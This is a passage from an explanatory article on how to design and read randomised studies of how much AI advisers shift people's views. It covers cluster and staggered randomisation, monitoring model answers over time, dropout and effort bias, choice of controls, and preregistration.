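| Almost none | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| 90% | 4.3 | 1.7 | 5.8 |

In the last row, an experimenter using a 2-point margin would conclude that the adviser's influence is negligible, although the adviser has moved the whole community by almost 6 points. The measured effect shrinks because users and non-users end up knowing the same arguments. If hearing the arguments from friends also moved users further, the measured effect would stay at 6 while the total effect grew. The measured effect could even be too large if people who are tired of hearing about the adviser react against it.

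The usual remedy is to randomise whole groups. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), people discussed the use of AI in healthcare, mostly in groups of five. The researchers assigned whole groups to have an AI system contribute or not, so nobody in the control groups read its messages. In a study of an AI adviser, the group might be a school or a town.

Randomising whole towns takes more participants than randomising individuals, because people in the same town resemble each other and each extra person adds less information. With 200 participants per town and a correlation of only 0.02 between their views, a study needs about five times as many people. People also talk to people in other towns, especially online, and nobody can withhold a free public chatbot from a town. This method suits a new product, or a study that gives some towns free subscriptions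 and measures the effect of the offer.

Staggered access is easier to arrange. A library service could introduce the adviser at its branches in random order over a year and compare the towns that have it with those still waiting. Every town eventually gets the adviser, which makes the plan easier to accept. But no control group remains after the last branch has it, so the comparison will miss influence that takes several years to build up. People in the waiting towns may also start using another chatbot.

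For longer periods, Metaxa and Engler propose continuous monitoring, which means putting the same questions to many models every day or week and saving the answers. Their main argument is that nobody can go back and collect the answers a model would have given last year. Suppose a town's views on meat change between 2026 and 2030. There will be a record of what its AI advisers told people only if someone kept one during those years.

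They recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times because a model's answers vary. Asking six models 200 questions a week, with each question repeated 20 times, produces 24,000 answers a week, or about 1.2 million a year, in one language. They also expect some companies to threaten legal action. An automated account doesn't receive the personalised answers that a long-standing user gets. The larger limit is that monitoring records only what advisers say. Tracking what people come to think requires repeated surveys of the same people alongside it, and without random assignment the link between the advisers' answers and people's views remains uncertain.

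### Unequal dropout and unequal effort

Random assignment makes the arms alike at the start, but dropout can make them differ by the end. Suppose 10% of the adviser arm and 2% of the control arm leave before the final rating. Those who stay shift by an average of 7 points in the adviser arm and 1 point in the control arm, for an apparent effect of 6 points. If the people who left would not have shifted at all, the true effect is 5.3. If they could have shifted by anything from −20 to +20 points, the true effect lies between 2.9 and 7.7, so we can no longer be sure that it exceeds a margin of 3.

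Dropout probably exaggerates influence more often than not, as in the persuasion experiments, but it hides influence if people leave because the adviser has already convinced them. The researcher should report dropout for each arm, calculate a range like the one above, and pay people who quit the conversation to give a final rating.

Unequal effort is harder to see. People who get a chatbot may be curious and read everything, while people sent to a search engine may open one page and wait for the time to run out. The adviser then looks more influential than it would against a thorough search. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* notes that no placebo exists for access to an AI model, so people know what they got and may try harder or give up accordingly.

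*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends logging active and idle time in every arm and reporting results with and without adjustment for time. Whether to equalise effort depends on the decision, as does whether to equalise the speed and volume of an adviser's replies. Removing inattentive participants after randomisation can bias the comparison in the same way as unequal dropout, for example if 20% of the search arm fails an attention check but only 5% of the adviser arm does. Checks done before randomisation avoid this problem.

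### Picking the control afterwards

In the invented study of sacrifices for future generations, the adviser's effect ranged from 1 to 9 points, depending on the control. Anyone who sees such results before choosing a control can choose the one that gives the conclusion they want, and can usually find a respectable reason for the choice.

Chance adds to the problem even when the controls are equivalent, because the estimates will still differ a little. Suppose the adviser's true effect is 3 points compared with each of four controls, with 251 people in every arm. Someone who always reports the smallest estimate will report 2.2 points on average, and someone who always reports the largest will report 3.8.

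Registering the control in a public, dated record before the study starts prevents this kind of picking. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory trial in which the control group had the internet but no AI models. The researchers registered the trial before participants began. They registered their analysis plan later, but before they knew which results belonged to which group. A registration for a study of influence should state the control and the reason for it, the margin, the wording of the question, and how the study will treat people who leave or break the rules.

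Registration does not stop a developer who can guess the results from choosing the most flattering control, such as a model closely related to the new adviser. Requiring at least two controls largely prevents this. One should be what people would otherwise use. The other should be thinking alone or an unrelated chat, which can reveal a lean that the new adviser shares with the first control. The study should give both results equal prominence, whichever its sponsor prefers.

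### Five questions for a published figure

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests a useful test: try to restate a claim in one sentence that names the people, the AI system, the size of the effect and its uncertainty, the alternative and the period. If the article or report doesn't contain enough information to do that, the figure isn't ready to use. Someone reading a claim about an adviser's influence can ask:

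1. Which control did the researchers use? "Compared with a control group" is not an answer. The control could be a chat about dogs, a leaflet for one side or last month's model.
2. Why that one? The reason should be a decision that someone faces, and a dated registration should contain it.
3. What did the people in the control arm actually do? Look for logs or direct questions about AI use, the time people spent, and dropout in each arm. If people could talk to users of the adviser, the figure may be too small.
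4. What margin did the researchers set, and when? Without one, "no significant difference" may only mean that the study was small.
5. What would the result be under another control? If the study has no second control, find out how far the first one moves people by itself.
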